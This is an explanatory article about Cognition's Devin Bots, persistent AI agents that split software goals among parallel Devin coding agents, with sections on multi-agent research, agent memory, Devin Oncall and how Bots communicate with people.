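# Devin Bots: Cognition's persistent agents for managing software projects

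## What Cognition launched in November 2026

Devin Bots are AI agents that manage software projects. Cognition, a San Francisco company that makes AI tools for programmers, launched them on November 17, 2026. A person gives a Bot a goal, such as making an Android version of an existing iPhone app. The Bot splits the work into pieces and starts several copies of Devin, Cognition's older AI programmer, to write the code. It then follows each piece until it is ready to go into the product, which can take days or weeks. A Bot also stays active between requests, keeps a memory of earlier work and can start a job without a new instruction. People in the field call this kind of agent a *persistent agent*.

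*Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026), a *Fortune* exclusive, was the first report of the launch. It drew on an interview with Scott Wu, Cognition's co-founder and chief executive. Dots and Duet are general-purpose persistent agents that can also run coding work, and both came out a few months earlier. Dozens of customers had early access to Bots, including Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service; Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies; and Reducto, which extracts data from documents. Cognition told Shao that usage in this group grew tenfold in two weeks.

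Bots became available on November 17, according to Cognition's press release, which ran in Japanese as ASCII.jp's *Cognition、AIエージェントのチームを率いてソフトウェア開発を進める「Devin Bots」を発表*. Neither the press release nor the entry introducing Bots in Cognition's *Release notes* gives a price. In April, seven months before Bots launched, Cognition (2026) set out plans for Devin itself: a free one, Pro at $20 a month, Max at $200, Teams with a minimum spend of $80, and negotiated prices for large organizations. A subscription fee would be a poor guide to what a Bot costs to run, since a single Bot may keep several agents working for a week.

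### How a small bug gets fixed

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but its website charges shipping on an order of exactly $50. The code checks whether the total is *greater than* 50, and a programmer can fix it by adding one character so that it checks for *greater than or equal to* 50.

A *coding agent* is an AI system that can make this repair by itself, using tools to read, write, run and test code over many steps. The language model at its center only produces text, but some of that text requests a tool, for example to search the shop's files for the word "shipping". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, such as to open a file or change a line, and the loop continues until the model's output marks the job as finished. *Devin*, a short reference entry on the programming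 site Real Python, lists the tools of Devin's cloud version as a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a web browser.

The shop's code sits in a *repository*, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes. Several programmers usually share one repository, so they avoid editing the official version directly, and so does the agent. It changes the character in a separate copy, called a *branch*, and opens a *pull request* (PR), which is a proposed change to the repository. The pull request shows the old line next to the new one and gives the reason for the change. A colleague reads it and may ask for corrections. Once accepted, the change is *merged* into the official code. The customer with the $50 order still sees no difference until a person or a script puts the new version on the shop's servers, which is called *deployment*.

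The colleague would like evidence that the repair works. *Automated tests* are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Perhaps the shop already had tests for a $40 order and a $60 order, and the bug got through because both passed. A careful repair includes a new test, for an order of exactly $50, that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Many projects run all their tests on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to check for, so passing the $50 test doesn't show that orders paid with a gift card work.

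The agent needs a computer to run tests. If it used the programmer's laptop, a bad command could delete the programmer's files. A *virtual machine* is a software-defined computer that is isolated from others, even on shared hardware, so the programmer can replace it if the agent ruins it. *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, a Cognition product page from before the November launch, describes Devin starting Windows, Mac and Linux virtual machines as needed, testing its work in a browser and recording the session. For the shop, the recording would show a $50 order passing through the checkout with no shipping fee.

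The *harness* is everything around the model: the loop, the tools, the standing instructions, the memory, and limits such as which repositories the agent may open. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, and much of Cognition's business depends on this. Cognition trains some of its own models, but Devin also runs on models from outside labs, including some that sell competing coding agents. Shao describes Bots as Wu's bet that the product around the models matters more as models get smarter.

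In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, which presented a service that investigates failures in running software, Cognition engineers Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that companies in that business, including their own former one, used to make up for weak models with very long prompts and specially trained models. These techniques did not scale as models became more intelligent, and builders ended up cutting prompts and reworking parts of the system that had started to get in the model's way. A good share of any harness therefore has a short life, which counts against Wu's view. He could still be right if the parts that last are the ones for directing agents and inspecting their work, which he stressed to Shao.

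### From a line to a task to a goal

The first widely used AI coding tools worked on one line at a time. GitHub Copilot began by suggesting code that a programmer could accept or ignore. In the shop's case, the programmer would have to hear about the complaint, find the right file and start retyping the faulty line before the tool could suggest anything.

Devin let programmers hand over a whole task. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), published on March 12, 2024, presented a system with a shell, a code editor and a browser inside an isolated computing environment. It could work alongside an engineer or complete a task alone for the engineer to review. A programmer could type "customers are paying for shipping at exactly $50, please fix" and come back to a pull request. The launch video went viral. Cognition also published Devin's score on SWE-bench, a test that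 researchers assembled from real problem reports in public Python projects, where an attempt succeeds if the project's own tests pass afterwards. Devin solved 13.9% of the problems it tried, compared with about 2% for the best earlier system working without help, but it still failed on about six out of seven.

Independent users had less success than the video suggested. In January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a small AI research lab, described a month of trying Devin on their own work. Of 20 tasks, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. They found it hard to tell in advance which tasks would work, and Devin could spend a day or more on an approach that could not succeed. The trial is weak evidence of how good Devin is now, because it covered only 20 tasks at one lab and is almost two years old. But pursuing a hopeless approach would be a more serious problem in a Bot, which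 is meant to run for weeks with less supervision.

Over the next year and a half, Cognition let people run more agents at once and from more places. With Devin 2.0, about a year after the first launch, users could start several Devins in parallel, each with its own cloud workspace, on a plan that started at $20. In July 2025 Cognition bought Windsurf, the maker of a code editor with built-in AI, days after Google had hired away Windsurf's chief executive. According to *Devin by Cognition*, a page on the launch-tracking site Product Hunt, a command-line version came out in April 2026 and Devin Desktop, a program for managing "fleets" of agents on the user's own machine and in the cloud, came out on June 3, 2026. In July 2026 Cognition acquired the Interaction Company, the startup behind an AI assistant called Poke, and later used the startup's technology in Bots.

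A person using many agents has to write each assignment, check on each agent and combine the results. In a press release on ASCII.jp, Cognition argues that this coordination has become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, and it offers Bots as the solution. In the same release, the head of Cognition's Japanese subsidiary describes the change as a move from instructing agents on individual tasks to entrusting them with a goal.

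The shop might give a Bot the goal "keep the checkout free of pricing errors". If the Bot monitors the shop's support channel in Slack, the workplace chat program, it can pick up the customer's complaint without anyone having to turn it into an assignment, start a Devin agent on the repair and continue until the pull request is ready to merge. It can handle later complaints the same way.

Cognition supplies templates for goals of this kind, and they show how wide a remit it has in mind:

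- Product Engineer takes requests for features and repairs, and sees each pull request through to the end of its review.
- QA Engineer tests every pull request in a real browser and attaches a recording.
- Android Engineer writes features for Android phones and delivers a version that testers can install.
- Latency Optimizer looks for the slowest parts of a system and tries once a week to speed up the worst one.
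- Software Factory searches an area of a product for bugs and possible improvements, and turns each into a small pull request.
- Chief of Staff follows a team's chat channels, hands out work to the other members and chases it until it is done.

Cognition has since added a template that orders food through DoorDash, according to its release notes.

Some of these goals have no end date. For example, Cognition (2026) said in a December 3 announcement that Bots were already keeping users' Android apps level with the iPhone versions and holding "P99 latency" under 150 milliseconds. That means 99 out of every 100 requests to a system get an answer within that time. Unlike the shipping repair, which a programmer can finish, a latency target can be missed again after someone else's change, so whoever is responsible for it has to keep measuring.

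Much of what Bots can do was available before the November launch. On its earlier product page, Cognition already offered to split a big task across parallel cloud agents, manage them and report back. *Do it all with Devin* (2026), a funding announcement Cognition published in September, described automations that start work when something happens in Slack or the code host GitHub, without anyone opening a chat. The November launch put these abilities in a persistent agent. In the release notes, Cognition defines Bots as "always-on Devins with their own identity, memory and permissions". A Bot can keep the same responsibility through hundreds of jobs, while an ordinary Devin session is tied to the job that started it.

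### Cognition's size

Cognition, which dates its start to 2024, raised more than $2 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $48 billion, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Accel. Less than three months later, on December 3, it announced another round of more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. For comparison, SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere in August valued the maker of the rival coding tool Cursor at $60 billion.

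Revenue has risen at a similar pace. The company's reported run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $492 million in May 2026 and almost $900 million on September 8. It passed $1 billion later in September and was above $1.4 billion by December 3. Some of this revenue comes from large firms such as Citigroup, whose chief executive, Jane Fraser, said in October that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin.

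Hardly any of that growth can be due to Bots, which had been on sale for 16 days when Cognition published the latest figure. Cognition calls them its fastest-growing product yet but does not report their revenue separately. Investors in the December round were mostly paying for Devin as it already was and for how they expected it to develop.

### "Self-driving software"

"Self-driving software is, I think, the direction that it's going," Wu told Shao, adding that it is always up to the human "where we're driving to". A person would choose the goal, such as an Android app that matches the iPhone app, and the Bot would decide which pieces to build, in what order, and with which agents. Wu was describing where he thinks software is heading, and did not claim that Bots can already do this.

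On October 15, Rachleff and colleagues at Cognition had introduced Devin Oncall as a step toward making customers' software self-driving. They meant only software already in use, where an agent investigates an alert and helps to repair the fault. By November the term also covered building new software, which is a rather different job to automate. When a website is down, everyone agrees on what a repair would look like. A new feature involves many small choices about what people want, and a Bot can get those wrong even if every test passes.

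The line between destination and route is also less clear than it is in a car. People still make some of the decisions along the way. Cognition's press release on ASCII.jp lists approving deployment to the live product, adding an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to another service) and deciding what the software should do. With the Software Factory template, the Bot also proposes destinations. A person assigns it an area of the product, and the Bot finds its own work there, adjusts to which of its pull requests people merge or close, and keeps the queue for human reviewers full. Human control then depends largely on how carefully someone reads that queue.

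## How a Bot divides a project among Devin agents

A Bot that receives a goal has to split it into tasks that single Devin agents can finish, assign those tasks, and combine the results. Cognition's release notes only outline this process, in which each Devin session runs on its own cloud machine. DeveloperZine's *Cognition、目標を受けて複数のDevinを指揮する「Devin Bots」を国内発表* (2026), a news item on the product's November 24 presentation in Japan, gives the same outline.

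The details come from an older feature, *managed Devins*, in which one Devin session coordinates several others. Its documentation page, Cognition's *Advanced mode*, recommends a Bot to anyone who wants "a persistent coordinator with its own chat, memory, and connections". Every Devin session can manage other Devins, and Cognition defines a Bot as a kind of Devin, so a Bot very probably coordinates its agents in the same way. The table marks where this inference is used.

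| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Break the goal into pieces | Documented for Bots |
| Choose where to make the cuts | Inferred |
| Write each agent's assignment and limits | Documented for managed Devins |
| Run the agents in parallel on separate machines | Documented for Bots |
| Check on agents, message them or stop them | Documented for managed Devins |
| Keep each agent going until its pull request is ready | Documented for Bots |
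| Resolve conflicts and put the results together | Documented for managed Devins |
| Revise the plan in light of the results | Inferred |

### Planning and assigning

In one of Cognition's examples, 50 files in a program all need the same change in how they request data. The coordinator analyzes the code, groups the files into independent packages, and starts a session for each package at once. Most goals don't divide so neatly. For those, the language model presumably reads the goal and the relevant code, then lists the pieces of work, much as it would plan a single repair.

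The pieces also have to be the right size. Cognition's rule of thumb is that Devin can most likely do a job that would take a person three hours. The company advises users to break harder jobs into well-defined steps and specify what counts as finished. A Bot does this preparation for the user, so a vague assignment may now be the Bot's mistake.

Each agent starts with a written assignment. The coordinator can attach a *skill*, which is a saved procedure for a particular kind of job, and a limit on how much computing the agent may use. By default, the coordinator starts the agents without asking anyone. Users can turn off a setting to see each batch of assignments first. Otherwise, they may not discover that the work was divided badly until the agents are already working.

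Agents work on their own virtual machines, each with its own copy of the repository. One agent's half-finished change can't break another agent's tests, but the other agent can't see the change either. Cognition's *Dynamic Workflows*, which documents a more structured way to coordinate agents, describes how they share code. An agent saves its changes to a branch and reports the branch's name, and the coordinator passes the name to whichever agent needs the code next. Agents can also share the coordinator's machine, but then those writing at the same time must edit different files.

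In a dynamic workflow, Devin first writes a short Python program that sets which agents run, in what order, and what each one receives. The program might send one agent to look for faults in each part of the code, pass every list of faults to a second agent for repair, and have a third agent check the repairs. Cognition suggests dynamic workflows for five or more independent pieces whose results need combining, or for work in stages. The system records each agent's result, so an interrupted run can resume where it stopped. A run can last at most seven days, so a Bot that uses workflows on a project of several weeks would need to start a series of them.

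### Combining the results and planning again

A coordinator can sleep while its agents work, and the system wakes it when one finishes or needs an answer. It can also send an agent further instructions, stop one that is stuck, or set itself a reminder to check on a long job. A coordinator could therefore cut short day-long dead ends like those in the Answer.AI trial. But it would first have to recognize that the approach was hopeless, which the agent in that trial failed to do.

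Finished pieces can conflict in two ways. If two agents changed the same line, Git, the program that keeps the history of most repositories, stops the merge and marks the conflict. Other conflicts produce no warning. For example, one agent's code may store prices in dollars while another's, in a different file, reads them as cents. Git merges the two branches, and only a test or a careful reader would catch that a $50 order now costs 50 cents. Cognition lists resolving conflicts among the coordinator's duties, but this second kind is harder for it to find.

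*What is MultiDevin?* describes Cognition's simpler solution from 2024, an early version in which a manager gave each worker a small task and merged the successful workers' changes into a single branch or pull request. If one or two workers failed, the manager left their changes out. This works for a backlog of unrelated repairs, where nine fixes out of ten are still useful. But an app without its sign-in screen is much less useful, so a Bot keeps each agent working until its pull request is ready.

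After that, the Bot has to plan again. It probably uses the same loop as in the shipping repair, but at a higher level, with the model requesting a whole piece of work, receiving a pull request or a report of failure, and then producing a new assignment, a correction or a question for a person. A dynamic workflow can also repeat a stage until a check passes or progress stalls.

### Bots that hand work to other Bots

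A team can have several Bots with different jobs, and Bots can message each other. According to Cognition, a user who shares Bots with a group can allow all the Bots in that group to message each other.

Suppose the shop has a QA Bot and a Developer Bot, which writes features. The QA Bot places an order of exactly $50 in a test version of the shop and finds a shipping charge. It sends the Developer Bot a description of the fault and the steps to reproduce it. The Developer Bot starts a Devin agent to fix the fault, the agent opens a pull request, and the QA Bot repeats the order.

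A Bot writes the assignments for its agents and can stop an agent, but two Bots have separate goals, memories and permissions, and neither is in charge of the other. This helps with testing, since the QA Bot does not start from the Developer Bot's assumptions about why the code is correct. However, neither Bot is responsible for resolving disagreements, so if the Developer Bot treats the charge as intended, the two could send the same bug back and forth until a person determines what the shop promised its customers.

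### An Android version of an iPhone app

The Android app in Shao's report is a bigger job, because the Bot has to build it first and then keep it consistent with the iPhone version. Cognition's *Devin Docs* list Mac virtual machines with Apple's iPhone simulator, and an Android emulator, a program that imitates an Android phone, so agents can run both apps and compare them.

Suppose the online shop has an iPhone app and gives a Bot this goal. The task list below is an invented example of how the Bot might divide the project. No task takes longer than three hours, in line with Cognition's rule of thumb, and the example assumes for simplicity that an agent takes as long as a person would.

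| Piece | Hours | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| List the iPhone app's screens and rules | 2 | – |
| Set up the Android project and its visual style | 3 | List of screens |
| Connect the app to the shop's server | 3 | Project setup |
| Sign-in | 2 | Server connection |
| Product list and search | 3 | Server connection |
| Product page | 2 | Server connection |
| Cart and checkout | 3 | Sign-in |
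| Order history | 2 | Sign-in |
| Notifications | 2 | Sign-in |
| Compare the whole app with the iPhone version and repair differences | 3 | All screens and notifications |
| Build a version for testers | 1 | Comparison |

A single agent would need 26 hours. The opening three pieces have to follow one another and take 8 hours, and the closing two take another 4, so for 12 hours there is work for only one agent. The six pieces in the middle add up to 14 hours and can run side by side. Checkout has to wait for sign-in, however, so the middle takes at least 5 hours no matter how many agents the Bot starts. With *n* agents, the project takes

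12 + max(14/*n*, 5) hours.

Two agents finish in 19 hours and three in 17. A fourth makes no difference. Three agents are thus only about one and a half times as fast as one. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that has to run in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed up the whole.

Combining the work also takes time. If the Bot fits the six middle pieces into the app one at a time, and each takes half an hour, the project takes 20 hours with three agents. The saving over a single agent falls from nine hours to six.

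Larger projects gain more from being divided. If there were ten times as much work on the screens, and the beginning and end took no longer (a generous assumption), one agent would need 152 hours, while ten would finish in 26, almost six times as fast. This also explains why Cognition recommends managed Devins for jobs that span many files or repositories.

A Bot could shorten the small project by starting the screens before the server connection exists. Four agents would then finish in 14 hours, not counting the time to combine their work. But the agents on the screens would have to guess what the connection will look like, and each might guess differently. Devin can also open *stacked pull requests*, a series in which each change builds on the one before. The next agent can then use the previous agent's code before a reviewer has approved it, but it may have to redo its own work if the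 reviewer asks for changes.

Keeping the Android app up to date is a different sort of job, with little to run in parallel. If the iPhone team adds payment by gift card a month later, an automation could alert the Bot when the change merges, and the Bot would work out whether the Android app needs it too. It would then assign the work, probably to one or two agents. Nobody would have to remember to update the Android version, which otherwise tends to fall behind. Some changes would still need a person, such as adding Apple Pay, which has no exact equivalent on Android.

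### Yan's case against teams of agents

The best-known argument against this way of working is *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay that Cognition co-founder Walden Yan published in June 2025. Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A coordinator asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The first makes scenery that would suit Super Mario, the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the coordinator has to combine the mismatched pieces.

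Yan argued that giving both agents the original request would help but would not solve the problem. Every action an agent takes depends on small, unwritten decisions about style, names, formats or how to handle odd cases. An agent that can't see other agents' decisions will make conflicting ones. Yan concluded that agents should share their full records, not just messages, and recommended a single agent that works through the job in sequence. If the job got too long, another model could compress the history into its key decisions.

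Yan repeated the case three months later in a session written up as jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. The shop's Android app shows how a detail could be lost this way. The iPhone code gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but the agent that lists the app's rules writes "free shipping over $50". The agent that builds the checkout follows the list exactly, so an order of exactly $50 doesn't get free shipping, which is the same bug that another agent repaired on the website.

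Supporters of agent teams start from the same limit on what one model can keep track of. Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, argues that a single agent on a large codebase loses important details as its conversation grows, and that an agent that works only on the database, for example, writes better database code. But a team also loses information whenever work changes hands. Osmani adds that three focused agents consistently beat one generalist that works three times as long, but experiments with coding agents do not show a consistent advantage.

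Cognition has since moved a long way toward teams of agents. In September 2026, it wrote that it had believed since its founding in 2024 that engineers should "delegate execution to swarms of agents". The 2024 manager-and-workers feature fits that account better than Yan's essay does. But Cognition's workflow guidance still reflects Yan's concern. The company advises users to choose a plain session, or at most a couple of managed Devins, when the parts of a job depend closely on one another or the job is small and sequential.

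A Bot's design partly addresses the objection. The coordinator holds the overall plan, so it can tell every agent to store prices in cents, and it can message an agent that is already at work. Any Devin session can also use Cognition's tools to search another session's full record. This comes close to the sharing Yan asked for, although an agent would still have to search for the right thing. Before Bots launched, Cognition also began giving a child session a short summary of its parent session when a person starts the child from the message box.

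Two agents that start together may still each choose a format for prices in the first few minutes, before either record contains anything. The Bot can avoid this by settling the format in the plan or by running the pieces one after another, though running them in sequence loses the time saved by parallel work. For decisions that nobody foresaw, the Bot has to rely on tests and review to find the conflict afterward.

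### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents, mostly using models from 2025 or earlier, and found that teams can do much better or much worse. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks, a result quoted in the Arize community's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*. The team also used far more computing. Research suits a team unusually well, because one agent can look up a company's board members while another looks up its competitors, and neither can break the other's work.

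In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on different types of task. They tested 180 combinations, using three families of models and four benchmarks. All the systems had comparable computing budgets, so a team could not do better just by using more computation. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

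The same study gives some support for using a coordinator. Teams whose agents worked without contact multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Teams also brought little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of a task. Today's models pass that level on many more tasks than the 2025 models did. If the pattern still holds, a Bot's agents would more often speed up a project than improve the result. However, none of the four benchmarks involved changing a shared codebase, so the figures can't be applied directly to Bots.

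In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in 150 records of agent teams, then looked for them in more than 1,600 records from seven systems, some of which wrote software. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored another's report. A larger share came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no clear rule for when to stop, and the rest from poor checking of results. Better communication alone would therefore leave most of the failures in place. The study did not compare how often each failure occurs with a single agent, which can also stop too early or skip a test, so some of these failures may not be caused by working in a team.

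The closest test of Yan's argument is *CooperBench* (2026) by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues. They built more than 600 programming tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, two agents added different features to the same code, and the features could clash unless the agents coordinated. Although the agents could exchange messages, they succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent building both features. Some messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents broke commitments to each other. The pairs had no coordinator, so the result applies more to Bots that message each other than to a Bot that directs its own agents.

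A larger project shows that teams of coding agents can work well when the task suits them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in almost 2,000 sessions, at a cost of around $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. But Linux was effectively one huge test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

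Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by bringing in GCC, an established compiler. GCC compiled most of the Linux files and the new compiler only a few, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. This was one project with no single-agent comparison, so it can't show how much time the team saved. In the Android example, the working iPhone app can serve as a similar reference, because an agent that is unsure about shipping on a $50 order can run the app to check. A Bot that builds a new product has no such reference, so each agent has to guess any rule missing from the Bot's plan.

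## How a Bot remembers a project and communicates with people

A Bot that looks after an Android app for months needs facts from its first week, but its language model can't retain them by itself. The model works only from the text in its *context window*, which has a fixed size. The files it opens, test results and messages from colleagues all take up space there. When the window is nearly full, the harness can use *compaction*. The model summarizes the older exchanges and continues in a new window that starts with the summary, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026). To use anything the summary omits, the model has to look it up again. A separate session starts without the summary.

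The code survives from one session to the next, but it rarely shows why someone wrote it that way. Leth (2026), in *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, gives an example from a food-journal app. The developer banned a word from the app's interface because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver, and replaced it everywhere, but didn't write the decision down. A few weeks later, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the word again in new text. The text was sensible, and nothing in the repository suggested that anyone had objected to the word.

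The shop could have the same problem. Its code shows that free shipping starts at $50, but not that the owner considered $40 and found that postage would use up the profit. An agent assigned to raise sales might well propose lowering it to $40.

### What Devin and its Bots store

Cognition keeps text outside the model and makes it available to later sessions. People write some of this text. *Knowledge* is a collection of instructions and advice that Devin can consult in every session, which Cognition compares to a new employee's briefing. A file called AGENTS.md contains context and instructions for a single repository. Devin automatically loads up to 16 KiB of this file, or a little under 3,000 words.

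Devin writes other notes itself. Its *Memory* feature saves preferences, corrections and lessons from a project for use in later sessions, and a process called *Dreaming* keeps the notes organized. A Bot has its own memory, which the system refines every night. It originally did this using the rules for personal memory, but Cognition has since written separate rules for Bots. Notes about a project can go out of date faster than notes about a person. Someone's preference for short replies may hold for years, while "the Android app can't take gift cards yet" becomes false as soon as an agent adds that feature.

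Cognition told Shao that a Bot remembers context across weeks. The company did not say how much a Bot retains or how often it recalls the right thing.

Work that repeats on a schedule depends heavily on these notes. A scheduled job starts a new Devin session each time it runs, so anything it uses from an earlier run must come from memory, the repository or the old session's record. Suppose a Latency Optimizer Bot tries to speed up the shop's search page and a reviewer rejects the change because it breaks accented letters. If nobody saves the reason, next week's session may try the same change. For a job with a long wait in the middle, the reminders that Cognition (2026) added on November 11 work better than starting a new session.

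### How saved notes go wrong

An agent's note can outlast the record of why it was written. *Episodic memory for coding agents* (Dolezal, 2026) describes an agent that saves a one-line note telling later sessions to run a project's tests with `make test-int`. The agent had found that the usual command failed because the tests couldn't reach their database, and that `make test-int` started the database first. A month later, `make test-int` fails too. By then Claude Code, which keeps session records for 30 days by default, may have deleted the record of the original session, so the next agent may not be able to find out why the note was written.

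Other notes were correct when written but are now out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that the memories ChatGPT saved in its earlier system tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time. If the shop raises its free-shipping threshold to $60, a Bot with an old note could report the new, correct behavior as a bug and assign an agent to change it back.

Some notes are wrong from the start. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) examined 107 sessions in which coding agents worked on a public software project. Agents rediscovered 68 facts in more than one task, and they learned one requirement for building the code in 59 separate sessions. That is a strong case for memory, but an earlier set of saved findings contained wrong file paths and a claim that its cited source did not support. Dolezal works for Dosu, which sells software for storing such findings, so the reported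 errors are more persuasive than the case for saving findings.

### Experiments on agents' memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes several tests of how Claude models learn from experience. In one, the models played Pokémon Red, a video game in which players earn badges as they advance, and could save notes to files. 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026) gives the results. Sonnet 3.7, an older model, recorded almost every battle, item and character. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one badge, and was spending much of its effort searching its notes. Fable 5 kept only nine files, with strategies, plans and rules it had checked, and earned four badges. A later model, Opus 5.5, finished the game. Newer models would probably play better even without notes, so we can't tell from these results how much the better notes helped.

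Claude also saved and reused an error while playing the game. It noted the wrong location for a building, relied on the note, and kept going in circles. Anthropic then ran its own version of dreaming, in which the model rereads the records of past sessions while idle. The model compared the note with the original record, corrected the mistake, and got through that part of the game.

Cognition uses the same word, but its short description of Dreaming mentions only organizing notes. If Dreaming doesn't also check notes against the session records, it could leave a wrong location in the notes uncorrected.

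In another Anthropic test, this one with a proper comparison, Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents, using either search alone or search and a wiki, a set of linked pages that a model had written about the documents. The 350,000 documents contained about 420 million *tokens*, the word fragments in which models process text, and less than 0.25% of them would fit in a context window of a million tokens. The answers met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and 53% with search alone, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. With only 25 questions, some of that difference could be chance. The wiki also did not clearly help on a task where a single document usually held the answer, and it took extra computing to build and maintain.

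Memory can make an agent worse. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which facts changed after agents had learned them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while one that only added notes scored 0.21, as did one that replaced old notes with the newest.

This matters for the Android project because the iPhone app it follows keeps changing. An agent with no notes would have to read the code, which is at least current. A Bot should therefore look up anything it can find in the code, such as the shipping threshold, and use its notes for information that isn't there, such as why the owner rejected $40. Each note should also link to its source conversation so that a later session can check it.

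### What starts work without a prompt

Cognition's automations can start work at a set time or respond to events in Slack, GitHub and Linear (a program for tracking a team's tasks). They can also respond to a *webhook*, an automatic message from another program, or to an incident in PagerDuty, a service that alerts engineers when something fails. A Bot can create automations for itself, and a setting controls whether a person must approve them first.

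Each kind of trigger misses some problems. If the shop's Bot places a test order every Monday, a fault that appears on Tuesday could go unnoticed for six days. An alert on failed payments starts work within minutes, but it would not have caught the original shipping bug, because every payment went through and customers paid too much. Only a complaint in the support channel or a test of that exact amount would have revealed it. A Bot with a goal as broad as "keep the checkout free of pricing errors" would need all three kinds of trigger.

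### Devin Oncall

Cognition has described event-driven work in most detail for Devin Oncall, a service it launched a month before Bots. Software companies usually have an engineer on call, day and night, to respond when a live system fails. With Oncall, a Devin agent first looks for the cause of an alert. It can also limit the damage, for example by restoring the previous version of the code, or open a pull request with a fix. Each Oncall agent has its own memory. Cognition also offers an on-call engineer template for Bots.

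Agents that investigate failures tend to stop at the first plausible cause. If the shop's checkout breaks ten minutes after a new version goes live, an agent may blame the new version without checking whether the payment company had an outage at the same time. Rachleff and colleagues added a second agent that reads the first one's recent reasoning and results and challenges such errors. The first agent still decides how to investigate.

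Cognition ran its own test of Oncall on SREGym-Lite, a set of 17 faults modeled on real incidents, in which an agent has to find the cause of a fault and stop the damage in a running system. Oncall succeeded on all 17 with each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition describes this as the highest score, but a competitor, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

An agent could also get all 17 faults right and still fail on a fair number of others. With a true success rate of 90%, its chance of a perfect score is 0.9^17, or about 17%. Much of the progress came from improvements in the models. The best published result with Claude Sonnet 5, the oldest model in Cognition's comparison, was 45.1%, using Claude Code. Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that real investigations are harder than the benchmark because they involve old, convoluted systems and huge amounts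 of data.

Customers' reports give some idea of how Oncall performs outside a test. At Reducto, Devin noticed a worrying pattern across several alerts and opened an incident long before the company's main alerts went off. RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, has Devin collect logs for faults that customers report and do the initial analysis, which let one team move several engineers back to product work. AngelList, an investment platform, said Devin handled half of its incidents from start to finish and identified the cause 3.5 times as often as Sky, the company's own system. If both worked on the same incidents, Sky identified the cause at most about 29% of the time, which makes it a weak baseline. Cognition chose which customers to feature, and it doesn't report how often Oncall identified the wrong cause or made an incident worse.

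### Where people talk to a Bot

A Bot joins a team's Slack as a member, and several colleagues can work with it there. They can also reach it through Cognition's web app, by text message (including iMessage), by phone, or in a group chat. An engineer might ask it in Slack for a video of a test and phone it later that day.

Some of this may come from the Interaction Company, which makes Poke. Cognition announced its purchase of the company on July 23, less than four months before Bots launched. Shao does not specify which parts of the startup's technology Bots use, but messaging seems most likely because it is the most obvious addition to what Devin could already do.

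An agent in a busy chat channel should reply only when needed. Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette* explains that telling the model to do this was not enough, because a model trained to answer questions tends to answer in close cases. The harness now adds a short note to each message it passes to the model, and keeps these notes from piling up in the context window. Cognition also had to change the agent's loop. Devin normally has to report back before it goes to sleep, but in Slack it can now finish without posting anything. Teams that want more certainty can set Devin to answer in a thread only when someone tags it.

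Colleagues can miss decisions when a Bot communicates through many channels. If the owner tells the Bot by text message that gift cards can wait until January, the designer who is discussing them with the Bot in Slack won't see that message. The Bot may be the only team member in both conversations, so the designer depends on it to pass the decision along.

### When a Bot needs a decision

A Bot contacts people when it is blocked or needs a decision. Devin's requests for things like passwords, approvals and network access appear as cards. Since November 12, it has combined requests of the same kind into one card if it makes them at the same time. This reduces interruptions at the start of a project, when a Bot may need access to many services at once. Questions that come up over several weeks would still arrive separately. In Slack, a person can answer a permission card with an Approve or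 Deny button, but a button is little help with a question such as whether the Android app should let people buy without an account.

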